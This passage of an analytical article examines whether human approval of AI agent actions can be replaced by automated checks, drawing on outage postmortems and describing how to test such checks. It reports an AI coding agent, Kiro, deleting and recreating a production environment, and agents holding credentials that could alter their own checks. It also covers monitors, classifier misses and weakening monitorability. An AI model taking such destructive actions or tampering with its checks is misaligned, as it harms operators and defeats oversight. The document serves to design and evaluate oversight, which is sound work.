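| Validator that checks new rules | It assumed that the program would supply 21 inputs |
| Safeguards inside the program | The program didn't check that a field existed before reading it |
| Staged rollout | CrowdStrike staged new versions of the program but not new rules |

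The tests and the earlier releases all showed only that the new rule type worked when rules ignored the 21st field, so they were not separate pieces of evidence that it was safe. Another hundred tests with a wildcard in that field would also have passed. Similarly, the validator failed because it relied on the rule type's definition, which did not match the program. An agent that writes both the code and its tests can go wrong in the same way.

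CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) gives three reasons for releasing the rules: the March stress test, "trust in the checks performed in the Content Validator" and the success of earlier rules. Each would have sounded reasonable at the time. A team reasons in much the same way when it stops reviewing an agent's changes because hundreds have caused no trouble, but that record may not show whether a new kind of change is safe.

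CrowdStrike released new versions of the program to its own staff first, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. Neither safeguard applied to rules, which the company classed as configuration data rather than code, so customers running an older version could still receive the faulty rule immediately. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. This protected machines that hadn't received it yet, but the number of Windows machines online didn't return to about 99% of its usual level until July 29.

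A human approver probably wouldn't have prevented the CrowdStrike outage. People took part in the earlier testing, and someone chose the wildcard test data by hand. An approver looking at the July rule would have seen 21 fields, as the definition required, and would have had to read the code of CrowdStrike's program to find the problem. Running the rule on a few real machines first would have exposed the problem almost at once, because affected machines crashed the next time Windows sent the program an event of the relevant kind. CrowdStrike now tests every new rule and releases rules in stages.

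### Google's untested code path

A staged rollout can also fail to test the part of a change that matters. Code that had already been rolled out to every region caused a worldwide Google Cloud outage on June 12, 2025. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from a customer whose online checkout was affected, reproduces Google's incident report in full.

The fault was in Service Control, the program that checks whether each request to Google Cloud is authorised and within its quota. On May 29, Google added a new kind of quota check and released it region by region. The release caused no problems because the new code ran only when a certain kind of policy appeared in the database, and none did during the rollout. On June 12, a policy with accidentally blank fields entered the database. Google copies these policies around the world within seconds, so the new code ran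 and crashed in every region at about the same time.

The rollout had shown only that Service Control could run without using its new feature. Jeon described a similar case, in which a release check passed although some of its tests never ran. At Google, however, the staged rollout worked as designed, with nothing skipped. Its record of success was accurate but provided no evidence about the faulty code.

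Google had not put the new feature behind a feature flag, a switch that lets engineers turn a feature on gradually after its code is in place. Google wrote in its report that a flag would have let it catch the problem in staging. That is plausible, but it assumes that someone would have tried a policy with blank fields there. A flag would more certainly have let Google turn the feature on one region at a time, so a crash would have affected far fewer customers.

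One control, an emergency switch that Google calls a "red button", did work and turned off the new code. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and had used the switch everywhere within 40. But in some of the largest regions, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database they shared, and full recovery there took up to two hours and 40 minutes. Google (2025) recorded an incident of about five hours for products such as Gmail and Google Docs.

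### Configuration changes at Cloudflare

Cloudflare carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites and protects them from attacks. It had two major outages within three weeks. In both, a configuration change reached its whole network without passing through the stages the company used for code.

*Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, by the company's chief executive (Prince, 2025), describes the earlier outage. Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to recognise automated visitors, and the model depends on a file listing the features of web traffic to consider. A database query produced a new file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent it to every server. A change to the database's permissions made the query return duplicate entries, which increased the list from its usual length of about 60 features to more than the software's limit of 200. The software crashed instead of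 rejecting the file.

Engineers were introducing the permissions change gradually, but that offered no protection because any part of the database could produce the file for the entire network. The gradual rollout also made the problem harder to diagnose. Updated parts of the database produced bad files while the other parts produced good ones, so the network kept failing and recovering, which led the team to suspect an attack.

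In Prince's timeline, an automated test detected the problem three minutes after the first customer errors, but engineers took almost three more hours to stop the bad files. A monitoring system's record of detecting faults within minutes can therefore be a poor guide to how long the damage will last.

The December 5 outage began with an urgent effort to protect customers from a newly disclosed security flaw. Cloudflare (2025) explains that engineers were gradually rolling out a larger memory buffer when they noticed an internal testing tool couldn't handle it. The engineers turned the tool off because customers' traffic didn't depend on it. That second change went through a system that updates every server within seconds, and triggered a bug that had been in the code for years. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare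 handled.

The change that looked riskier went through a staged rollout and did no harm. The outage came from a change that only switched off an internal tool, and a person or a classifier could easily have labelled that change low risk. Engineers had followed a written procedure and used an off switch that had worked in earlier incidents, but nobody had used it on that type of rule before.

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) compares the company's processes for releasing software and configuration changes. New software goes first to traffic from Cloudflare's employees, then to growing shares of customers, beginning with those on free plans. If something looks wrong at any stage, the system can reverse the release without waiting for a person. Configuration changes had none of these protections. The company had begun fixing this after the November outage but hadn't finished by December 5.

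The exemption existed because attackers change their methods quickly, and a defence that takes a day to reach every server may arrive too late. CrowdStrike also sent out its rules quickly to keep up with new threats, while Google wanted quotas to be consistent everywhere. But Cloudflare later concluded that its own teams rarely needed near-instant changes.

Teams running agents can easily create a similar exemption by accident. At PocketOS, deleting data through the API skipped the 48-hour delay that protected people using the dashboard. An agent that can edit a feature flag or a row in a settings table may be able to change a live system without a pull request, a test run or a staged rollout.

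Human approval of every change would have been impractical in November, because there was a new file every five minutes, or 288 a day. Cloudflare chose an automated remedy instead. It reported in May 2026 that it now releases most configuration in stages, and that software that can't read a new file keeps using the old one. It has also written its engineering rules into its AI code review system. When the AI finds a possible violation, a person must review the change too. The automated check therefore adds human review where it may matter most.

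### Failing open after an outage

Google and Cloudflare both responded by making some of their controls fail open. Google plans to let Service Control keep serving requests when one of its checks breaks. Cloudflare will sometimes let web traffic through without a bot score instead of showing visitors an error page.

Failing open, which means letting traffic through when a check breaks, is sensible for a bot score because a few extra bots do less harm than a website that nobody can reach. When a check on an agent's actions breaks, making the agent wait usually causes only a delay, whereas letting it continue could destroy a database. A team that copied the fail-open policy without considering this difference would lose its protection whenever the check failed. Cloudflare now decides case by case whether a component should fail open or closed.

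### Repairs that depended on the broken system

On October 4, 2021, Facebook and the company's other services went offline. Facebook (2021) reported that during routine maintenance, a command meant to assess the capacity of its backbone, the network connecting its data centres, unintentionally disconnected all of them. Facebook had an audit tool to block such commands, but a bug prevented the tool from stopping this one. An automated check that replaces human approval of an AI agent's actions would serve the same purpose as this tool.

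Another automatic mechanism then made the outage worse. Facebook's name servers tell other computers where to find its services. According to Communications of the ACM, the servers lost contact with the data centres and withdrew the announcements that let the rest of the internet reach them. This makes sense when other servers can take over, but every server had lost contact at the same time, so nobody outside could reach them even though they were all still running.

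Facebook's staff then had difficulty restoring the service, according to Cloudflare's *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet*. This is unsurprising, since engineers normally manage distant equipment over a network, and the network had failed.

Facebook hasn't explained what was wrong with the audit tool, and it declined to give Communications of the ACM any more detail. The tool might have been broken for months, or it might have worked for every command except this one. Routinely testing the tool with a command it should block would probably reveal the first problem but could easily miss the second.

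Outages at Google and Cloudflare also cut people off from systems they needed to respond. Google posted its first public report about an hour late because its status page had gone down too. Some customers lost their own monitoring because it ran on Google Cloud. In both Cloudflare outages, security controls kept engineers from reaching tools they needed. In the November outage, many customers couldn't log in to change their settings because the login page used a Cloudflare product that was down.

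A team that expects to roll back an agent's mistakes should therefore consider whether it could still do so after a serious one. A rollback that normally takes two minutes may be impossible if the agent has broken the login system that protects the rollback tool. The live system and its recovery then have a common cause of failure, which is the risk that the beta factor describes. Cloudflare has since created backup ways to authorise access to 18 important services, and more than 200 employees practised its emergency procedures in April 2026.

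*Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?* (Gunawi et al., 2016) studied hundreds of outages at internet services and found that duplicate equipment often wasn't enough because a step in the recovery process failed. To recover, a service has to detect the failure, switch to a replacement and have a replacement that works, so counting spare copies leaves out most of the risks. GitLab's rejected emails were a failure of detection, and its empty storage was a failure of the replacement. Google's overloaded database shows that switching back to normal operation can create a new problem.

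### The AWS outage and the Kiro coding agent

In December 2025, Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had an outage that the Financial Times later linked to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Amazon disputed the story in a published reply, and GeekWire describes both sides.

| | Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | A 13-hour interruption to a system that customers used | A brief interruption to one service, in one of 39 regions, with no customer inquiries |
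| What happened | Engineers let Kiro make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | An engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected |
| Explanation | Engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without human intervention | User error, which could have happened with any tool or by hand |
| Another outage | AI tools had been involved in a second recent disruption | No second event affected AWS, and the one reported happened elsewhere in Amazon |

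The outage affected Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, in a region in mainland China. The Standard reported both the 13-hour figure and an AWS spokesperson's description of the event as brief. Thirteen hours is long for an outage, but losing a spending report for that long does little damage compared with losing a database.

The two accounts conflict less than Amazon's tone suggests. In its published reply, Amazon doesn't deny that Kiro deleted the environment, and the newspaper's sources don't seem to dispute that the permissions were too broad. They disagree mainly about whom or what to blame. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same permissions could have done the same damage by hand, but that doesn't show that an engineer would have been equally likely to do it. According to The Decoder, Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more frequent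 with AI tools.

It is also unclear from the published accounts whether anyone approved Kiro's action. According to Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans*, Kiro normally needs approval from two people, but in this case it had the engineer's own permissions. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before taking any action. The engineer may have turned these requests off, or may have seen one and approved it. If the engineer approved a request, the outage is an example of an approval gate that failed; otherwise, it is an example of what can happen without one.

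Afterwards, AWS introduced several safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production systems. The Stack pointed out that Amazon didn't say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access for agents. Narrower permissions might have prevented the deletion without any review. Still, Amazon blamed the outage on human error, and part of its response was to require a second person's involvement.

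A separate dispute followed outages at Amazon's online shop in March 2026. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that AI-written code caused none of them. In that incident, an engineer followed incorrect advice that the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Requiring the same engineer's approval would not have helped, because the engineer already believed the advice. A colleague who knew the wiki was out of date might have objected.

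NDTV relayed a report, based on internal documents, that Amazon had begun a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 critical retail systems. Engineers needed two reviews before releasing a change to any of these systems. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it had not introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. Both could be true if the two reviews applied to every change, whether or not an engineer had used AI.

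### Four shared causes

The outages fall into four groups, although some belong in more than one.

| Shared cause | Examples | What an extra control would have needed |
|---|---|---|
| A shared assumption | CrowdStrike's tests never used the 21st field, and Cloudflare's software expected every input to be valid | Test data chosen without relying on that assumption, including invalid data |
| A route exempt from the checks | CrowdStrike's rules, Google's policies and Cloudflare's configuration reached everyone at once | Coverage of every route by which a change can reach a live system |
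| Recovery that depends on what failed | Facebook's network, GitLab's emptied secondary and Cloudflare's login system | Separate equipment and a separate way to gain access |
| A control that had silently stopped | GitLab's daily backup and its alerts, and possibly Facebook's audit tool | Regular tests with a known answer, and someone responsible for running them |

The difficulty models from reliability theory mainly describe the first group, in which working checks tend to miss the same hard cases. In the other three groups, the checks were not applied to the change, couldn't operate or no longer ran. A team could measure a very low joint miss rate on ordinary pull requests and still be exposed to all three of these kinds of failure, because the measurement wouldn't cover configuration changes or days when the login system is down.

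In each group, adding more of the same control would have helped very little. GitLab could have run its daily backup every hour and still had nothing in storage, and a longer staged rollout of Google's code would still have found no fault until the kind of policy that triggered it appeared. But some small changes would have kept the controls from failing together. GitLab could have tried restoring a backup once a month, and CrowdStrike could have included one test with a specific value in the 21st field. These remedies are obvious in hindsight, but before an outage a team has to choose among hundreds of assumptions it might test.

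The AWS outage may belong with the exempt routes if Kiro normally needed two approvals but could skip them by using an engineer's permissions. AWS hasn't published enough about its other controls to show whether several failed together.

### The outages that didn't happen

Postmortems are a biased sample because companies write them about the times their controls failed. If a test blocks a dangerous change, the developer fixes it and nobody writes a report. In May 2026, Cloudflare said that one of its systems had started a staged release more than 50 times in a week. Cloudflare's outage reports can't show how many faults such releases have stopped.

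Finding several failed layers in a postmortem doesn't prove that the failures were correlated. Suppose a company has five layers that each miss 10% of harmful changes, independently of one another. One harmful change in 100,000 will get past all five. If the company has a million harmful changes, it can expect ten outages, and every postmortem will list five failed layers. A reader who saw only those reports might conclude that the layers always fail together, even though the layers stopped the other 999,990 changes.

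The reasons that controls failed are better evidence of a shared cause than the number that failed. CrowdStrike's development tests, stress test and earlier releases all missed the fault because of the wildcard in one field, so they did not fail independently. GitLab's case is more mixed. The emptied secondary and the unused disk snapshots were connected to other parts of the incident, but the outdated backup program was a separate mistake. Postmortems can therefore show that shared causes exist and how they work, but not how often they occur.

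Outage reports occasionally record controls that worked. Google Cloud (2026) reports that a brief voltage drop in July 2026 interrupted both power supplies at a data centre used by Google. The backup power for one supply took over, but the backup for the other failed. Two of the three affected rows of machines switched to the working supply, while the third overloaded a circuit breaker and lost power. The cooling system also failed, and its spare was unavailable because of construction work. Google described the successful backups only because others failed, since customers would probably never have heard about the voltage drop if every backup had worked.

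Companies also write these reports about themselves, often within days of the outage. Prince's account gives about three hours for the main part of Cloudflare's November outage, while Cloudflare's later plan gives roughly two hours and ten minutes. Claims about what would have prevented an outage are even less certain, because nobody can repeat the same events with the proposed fix in place.

The outages are poor evidence for keeping human approval as it was, because people were involved in most of them. An engineer at GitLab deleted the wrong data, CrowdStrike's staff chose unrepresentative test data by hand, and Cloudflare's engineers followed an approved procedure. Someone who read Google's policy before it entered the database might have noticed the blank fields, but the incident report doesn't say whether anyone read it. Another person could have helped in some cases, particularly at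 GitLab, but probably not at CrowdStrike. Reports of failed human approvals would have the same bias, since people don't usually write postmortems when a reviewer refuses a bad change.

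## How to test whether a gate can be removed

Published catch rates vary too much for a team to rely on them. Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands they saw, while scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports that players of a game about approving agents' commands missed about one threat in three over 40,000 plays. A team can instead measure how often its own reviewers and its own automated check catch dangerous actions, and it can do most of this while the gate is still in place.

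| Premise | What to measure | What would count against removing the gate |
|---|---|---|
| The gate stops little and costs much | Harmful actions that people refuse, and the time they spend on prompts | The harm they stop would cost more than their time |
| The check catches what the person would have caught | Harmful actions that only the person stops | There are many of these, or a few severe ones |
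| It catches them in time | Time until the check stops the action, compared with time until the damage is permanent | The damage finishes first |
| People and agents behave no differently | Errors per change before any check runs, with and without the gate | Errors rise when the gate goes |
| The check is running | Whether it stops a known fault on a regular schedule | A known fault gets through |

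### Running the check silently

In a silent run, often called shadow mode, the check judges every real action but the person still makes every decision. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes software for controlling what agents may do. The software has such a mode, which records what would have happened if the system had followed the check.

Approvers shouldn't see the check's verdict during the run, because the team wants to know what they notice unaided. If the team might later keep both layers and show approvers the verdict, it should test that arrangement too, because people watch less closely when they have an automated aid.

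A silent run is simple for a replacement check, which judges the same proposed action as the person. It is harder for tests, monitors and other later checks, because an action that the person refuses never reaches them. The team would have to run the refused actions in a disposable copy of the system and see whether, and how soon, the later check raises an alarm. Otherwise it will have no data on the cases where the gate stopped a harmful action. For the customer-table migration, this means running the refused script on a copy of the database and seeing whether anything reports the lost phone numbers.

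The team can then count the harmful actions that both layers stopped, those that only the check stopped, and those that only the person stopped. The last group matters most for the decision, and someone should read each case in it to judge how much damage the action would have done. Harmful actions that both layers missed won't appear in these counts unless someone discovers them another way.

People also refuse harmless actions, so the team needs to agree on what counts as harmful before the test starts. Reaching agreement can be hard. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, three language models simulated reviewers with different attitudes to risk and labelled the same 125 agent actions. The pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 of them safe, while the cautious one labelled only 45 safe.

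### Planting known faults

Harmful actions are rare, so a silent run may collect only a handful in a month. Seeded faults provide more cases, all known to be harmful. At a permission prompt, the team can change only the displayed text, as Anthropic did.

The check can judge hundreds of seeded faults in an afternoon, but people have to be tested more slowly because they will look harder if every tenth prompt is dangerous. Suppose a team plants one fault in every 200 prompts, and 20 developers each answer 100 prompts a day. The developers would take about 30 working days to see 299 faults between them. They should know that such tests happen, but not when.

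The test also needs harmless cases, because a check that blocks everything would catch every seeded fault. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) gave 12 AI models correct and faulty versions of 114 small hardware designs, one version at a time. In total, the models rejected correct designs 325 times and missed faulty ones 59 times. One model, Llama 3.3 70B, flagged 74% of the faulty designs but identified the real fault in only 41%. A team should therefore read the reason for each block as well as count the blocks, because a check that stopped a dangerous command for a mistaken reason may not stop the next one.

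### How many faults are enough

If a check misses 1% of harmful actions, the probability that it stops all of 299 independent ones is 0.99^299, or just under 5%. So if a check stops all 299, we can conclude with 95% confidence that it misses less than 1% of cases like these. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives this sample size and the larger ones needed for rarer failures. A single miss considerably increases the number of cases needed.

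| Miss rate to rule out | Faults needed with no misses | Faults needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

*CORE-RL* (2026), which applies the same statistics to programs that control simulated robots, points out that the number of trials needed grows quickly as the observed failure rate approaches the limit. A check with a true miss rate of 0.5% meets the 1% standard, but it would stop all 299 faults only 22% of the time, so it would usually fail the test. A team that expects an occasional miss should plan a larger test from the start rather than keep adding faults until the result looks good.

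Few current checks would come close to passing. At the 11% miss rate in Anthropic's experiment, a classifier would miss about 33 of the 299, and the result would then depend on how many of those 33 a person stops. Even if the person stopped none, their true catch rate on actions the classifier misses could still be as high as 9%. That might be low enough to justify removing the gate for minor actions, but not where one missed action could destroy a business.

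These calculations assume that the faults are independent. Three hundred variations on "delete this folder" are closer to one test than to 300. Kaur gives a standard correction that multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of faults in each family of variations and ρ is how strongly results within a family resemble each other. With families of ten and a ρ of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so 299 faults provide about as much information as 157 independent ones.

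### Why planted faults may be easier

A clean result puts an upper bound on the miss rate only for faults like the planted ones. As Kaur notes, the bound can't be applied to real use unless the team has some reason to think real faults resemble the planted ones, and they often don't.

Mahmud compared real and planted bugs in 42 hardware designs. The 12 models missed 28 of 504 real bugs, which other AI models had introduced while writing code, but only nine of 504 planted ones. Ten of the 12 models missed more real bugs than planted ones. Mahmud suggests that a planted bug changes one visible symbol, such as a plus to a minus, while a real one is part of code that an AI wrote to look right. If reviewers of agent actions also missed real faults about three times as often, a 1% miss rate on planted faults would mean about 3% on real ones. Nobody has shown that this ratio holds for agent actions,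 and reviewing hardware code is very different from approving shell commands.

Seeded faults can also make a check look worse than it is. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) cites earlier research in which faults planted by hand had this effect on test suites, while carefully chosen automatic changes were a reasonable guide. The best seeded faults are probably copies of the team's own incidents and near misses, with the details changed so that nobody recognises them. A team should also confirm that each fault causes harm. Mahmud removed six designs that had failed their tests only because of quirks in the simulator, which had accounted for half of the apparent misses.

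### What each extra stop costs

Suppose people answer a million permission prompts, spending ten seconds on each, and a classifier checks the same actions. Suppose also that one action in 1,000 is dangerous. The example takes one figure from Anthropic's experiment, where people stopped six dangerous commands out of 1,053 that the classifier would have allowed.

The prompts take ten million seconds, or about 2,800 hours. They include 1,000 dangerous actions, and at Anthropic's rate people would stop 5.7 that the classifier missed. Each extra stop therefore costs about 490 hours of attention, or 12 weeks of full-time work. In general:

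hours per extra stop = seconds per prompt ÷ (3,600 × share of actions that are dangerous × share of dangerous actions that only the person stops)

This is clearly not worthwhile if the action would have overwritten a scratch file, which Anthropic rates at zero on its ten-point scale of harm. It may be worthwhile if the action would have destroyed a production database. If 50 people couldn't work for two weeks without the database, that would be 4,000 lost working hours, not counting any customers who leave.

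The answer is very sensitive to the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Hours per extra stop |
|---|---|
| None | 490 |
| Each prompt takes 16 seconds, the median that Hossain and colleagues measured | 780 |
| Only one action in 10,000 is dangerous | 4,900 |
| People stop 60% of what the classifier misses | 42 |
| The gate covers only production systems, where one action in 100 is dangerous | 49 |

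The estimate also rests on only six stops. Even if the 1,053 commands were independent, six stops would be consistent with anything from about 220 to 1,300 hours per stop. The example leaves out the disruption to people and the time the agent spends waiting, which would make the gate look worse. It also leaves out any care that agents or developers take because they know a person will check.

The last row of the table is the most useful for setting policy. In this example, asking for approval only on production systems means each extra stop takes a tenth of the effort, even though the person is no better at spotting danger. It also means fewer prompts, which might make the person better at spotting danger.

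### Conditions on the check

A good score in a trial isn't enough, because the check may later break or lose its independence.

The later automated check should fail closed, and so should escalation to a person. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends passing unanswered requests to a second reviewer or falling back to a safe default. For a destructive action, the safe default is to refuse.

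The team should regularly test the check with a seeded fault that it must stop. If the test runs every day and a missing result also raises an alarm, a check that has stopped working can go unnoticed for a day at most, rather than the two weeks that Jeon's did.

The agent must not hold credentials that can change the check, its settings or its records. The agents at Bashi AI held such credentials, so only a later recomputation from GitHub's records showed which merges had met the company's rule. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), an AI safety report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, similarly recommends monitoring agents independently instead of relying on their own reports, and keeping the controls for stopping an agent out of its reach.

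The check should also work differently from the layer before it. In the design Anthropic described in March, the classifier that judges Claude's actions is itself a Claude model. Asking such a model several times is unlikely to help much. When Mahmud took five answers from each of three models, all five answers matched on 93% to 94% of designs, and a majority vote made none of the models more accurate.

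Another method is to judge a command by what it does. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes "make clean && make", a routine command that deletes old build files and rebuilds a program. The same command can be harmless in one project and destructive in another, depending on what the project's scripts tell it to delete. The paper's system, Caper, therefore checks the effects. On dangerous tasks designed around this problem, it let harm through in 7.8% of cases, compared with 35.3% to 94.1% for six existing systems. It blocked 1.0% of matching harmless tasks. Predicting the effects reduced harm but not false alarms, while observing the actual effects reduced both. Many of these tasks were designed to defeat checks that read only text, so the advantage in ordinary use is probably smaller.

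If the case for removal relies on undoing mistakes, people should rehearse the undo before removing the gate. They should restore a backup from start to finish, using a login that doesn't depend on the system they are restoring, and time it. The premise about timing depends on how long a restore takes, which at GitLab was around 18 hours.

### Removing the gate for one class of action

To test whether people and agents behave differently without the gate, the team has to remove it somewhere, because it stays in place during a silent run. The sensible place is one narrow class of action whose mistakes are easy to undo. *Agent libOS* does this after its silent mode. Its model can help approve only a fixed list of low-risk operations, such as reading files and comparing versions, and each permission works once and soon expires.

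The team should choose at random who works without the gate, instead of letting developers decide for themselves, as at Vercel. It should assign whole repositories or groups of developers rather than single changes, because a developer who stops expecting a reviewer on one change will carry that habit to the next. The team can then compare how many errors the groups make before any check runs, how many tests they write and how many changes they submit.

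The team should write down its stopping rules before the trial starts, as Vercel did, but it should base them on the usual failure rate for that class of change. Suppose people normally revert 0.4% of such changes, so the team expects two reverts in 500. If the rate hasn't changed, a rule that ends the trial at the sixth revert has a less than 2% chance of stopping it. That chance is 93% if the rate has risen fivefold, but only 55% if it has tripled. To catch smaller increases reliably, the team would have to include more changes in the trial or accept more false alarms. One severe incident should end the trial regardless of the number of reverts, and the gate should return automatically if the check stops running.

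After a successful trial, the team can remove the gate for most actions in the class but keep sending a small random share to a person for approval. The team can then still count the actions that a person stops but the automated checks would not.

Test results no longer apply once the agent, the check or the work changes. An update can improve a check overall and still make it miss attacks it used to catch. After Anthropic strengthened auto mode's classifier, Apollo Research tested it on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Misbehavior by newer agents may also be harder to catch. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the UK AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that make agents monitorable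 are weakening, some faster than expected.

Repeating the full test after every update would be expensive. A team could instead try the check on 59 fresh faults after each update and save the full test for a new model or a new kind of work. Catching all 59 is enough to rule out a miss rate of 5%. The faults have to be fresh because engineers will have adjusted the check to catch the old ones.

### Between keeping the gate and removing it

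A team can also approve plans instead of single actions, although a plan can leave out the detail that causes the harm. Approving a plan is more useful if software then checks that the agent follows it. For example, if the approved plan for the phone numbers requires that no customer lose a number, a program can test that before the agent deletes the old column.

Sampling finished actions takes little effort, but it finds rare harm slowly. If one action in 1,000 is harmful and the check misses 11% of those, about one action in 9,100 is harmful and gets past the check. An auditor who reads 500 random actions a week would come across one every 18 weeks on average, and would still have to recognise it. Sampling risky-looking actions more often helps, unless the harm is among the actions that look safe.

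Escalating only low-confidence cases to a person saves the most human attention, but it doesn't catch errors the check makes with high confidence, such as when Anthropic's classifier was wrong about what users had agreed to. Fixed rules avoid this problem for known dangers. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval gate that first blocks actions on a forbidden list, then allows those on a safe list, and sends the rest to a person.

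The team can also limit what the agent can access, so that fewer actions need a gate. Willison would prefer to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. An agent with no access to the production database can't delete it, even if no one reviews its actions.

### Who should have to prove what

Monperrus argues in *The End of Code Review* (2026) that mandatory human review of code is no longer necessary. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on it, and studies at Microsoft found that reviewers mostly comment on style and small improvements and rarely find deep faults. Monperrus adds that when agents write the code, people can't keep up, so they approve whatever looks right. He proposes that another agent review the code instead, with people stepping in for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code.

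The argument about capacity is convincing, and Anthropic's 30,000 merges a day illustrate it well. The argument about quality is weaker. Monperrus argues that as agents improve, they will miss fewer of the faults a person would have caught, and concludes that the remaining ones no longer justify human review. That may be true for routine changes, but the paper doesn't measure how many such faults remain. Much of its evidence concerns how well agents write and repair code. Monperrus acknowledges that an agent may overlook the same flaws it tends to produce, and recommends using several different models and specialised security reviewers, which would help only to the extent that they miss different flaws.

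Bengio and colleagues start from the opposite default. They agree that people can't approve every action and that constant prompts wear down attention. But they describe a growing consensus among agent platforms that an agent should pause before consequential actions and continue only after an explicit, recorded decision. They would relax approval as an agent proves reliable, so that its autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default".

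*Oversight Has a Capacity* simulates a reviewer who makes no mistakes for a fixed number of requests and then gets steadily worse. With a capacity of 25 requests, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the reviewer was sent all 125 actions, compared with 42% when the reviewer was sent 64% of them. An attacker could exploit this fatigue by hiding a malicious request among harmless ones. These results follow from an assumed fatigue curve, not from observations of people. The safest setting still sent most actions to the reviewer, partly because the automated guard was weak and the actions were deliberately hard. The simulation therefore supports being selective about which actions need human approval, but gives little support for removing approval entirely.

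AWS uses similar reasoning to sort actions into three tiers. Low-risk, reversible actions run freely, medium-risk ones run while an operator receives a notice, and high-risk or irreversible ones wait for approval. The middle tier is a form of later check, and it protects against an action only if the operator reads the notice and can undo the action before the damage is permanent. A team should therefore measure how long that response takes before assigning any actions to this tier.

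Mitchell and colleagues object to treating the reviewer's weakness as fixed. They would rotate reviewers, train them to recognise fatigue and give them regular practice at the work they supervise. This is a fair objection to any test that compares a new classifier with tired people using a bad prompt. Hossain and colleagues cut approvals of unsafe requests by more than half just by changing the text of the prompt, so a team should try improving the gate before testing whether it can be removed.

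Monperrus, AWS, and Bengio and colleagues all keep human approval for the riskiest actions. They differ mainly over routine work, where Monperrus would remove the gate unless there is a reason to keep it, and Bengio and colleagues would keep it until the agent has a record that justifies removing it. For changes that take minutes to undo, starting without a gate does little harm even if it turns out to be a mistake. For actions that could destroy the only copy of something, the burden of proof should be on whoever wants to remove the gate.

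All of these policies also depend on a person or system to sort actions into routine and risky. That sorting therefore needs to be tested with its own seeded faults, which should be dangerous changes that look routine, like the one behind Cloudflare's December outage.
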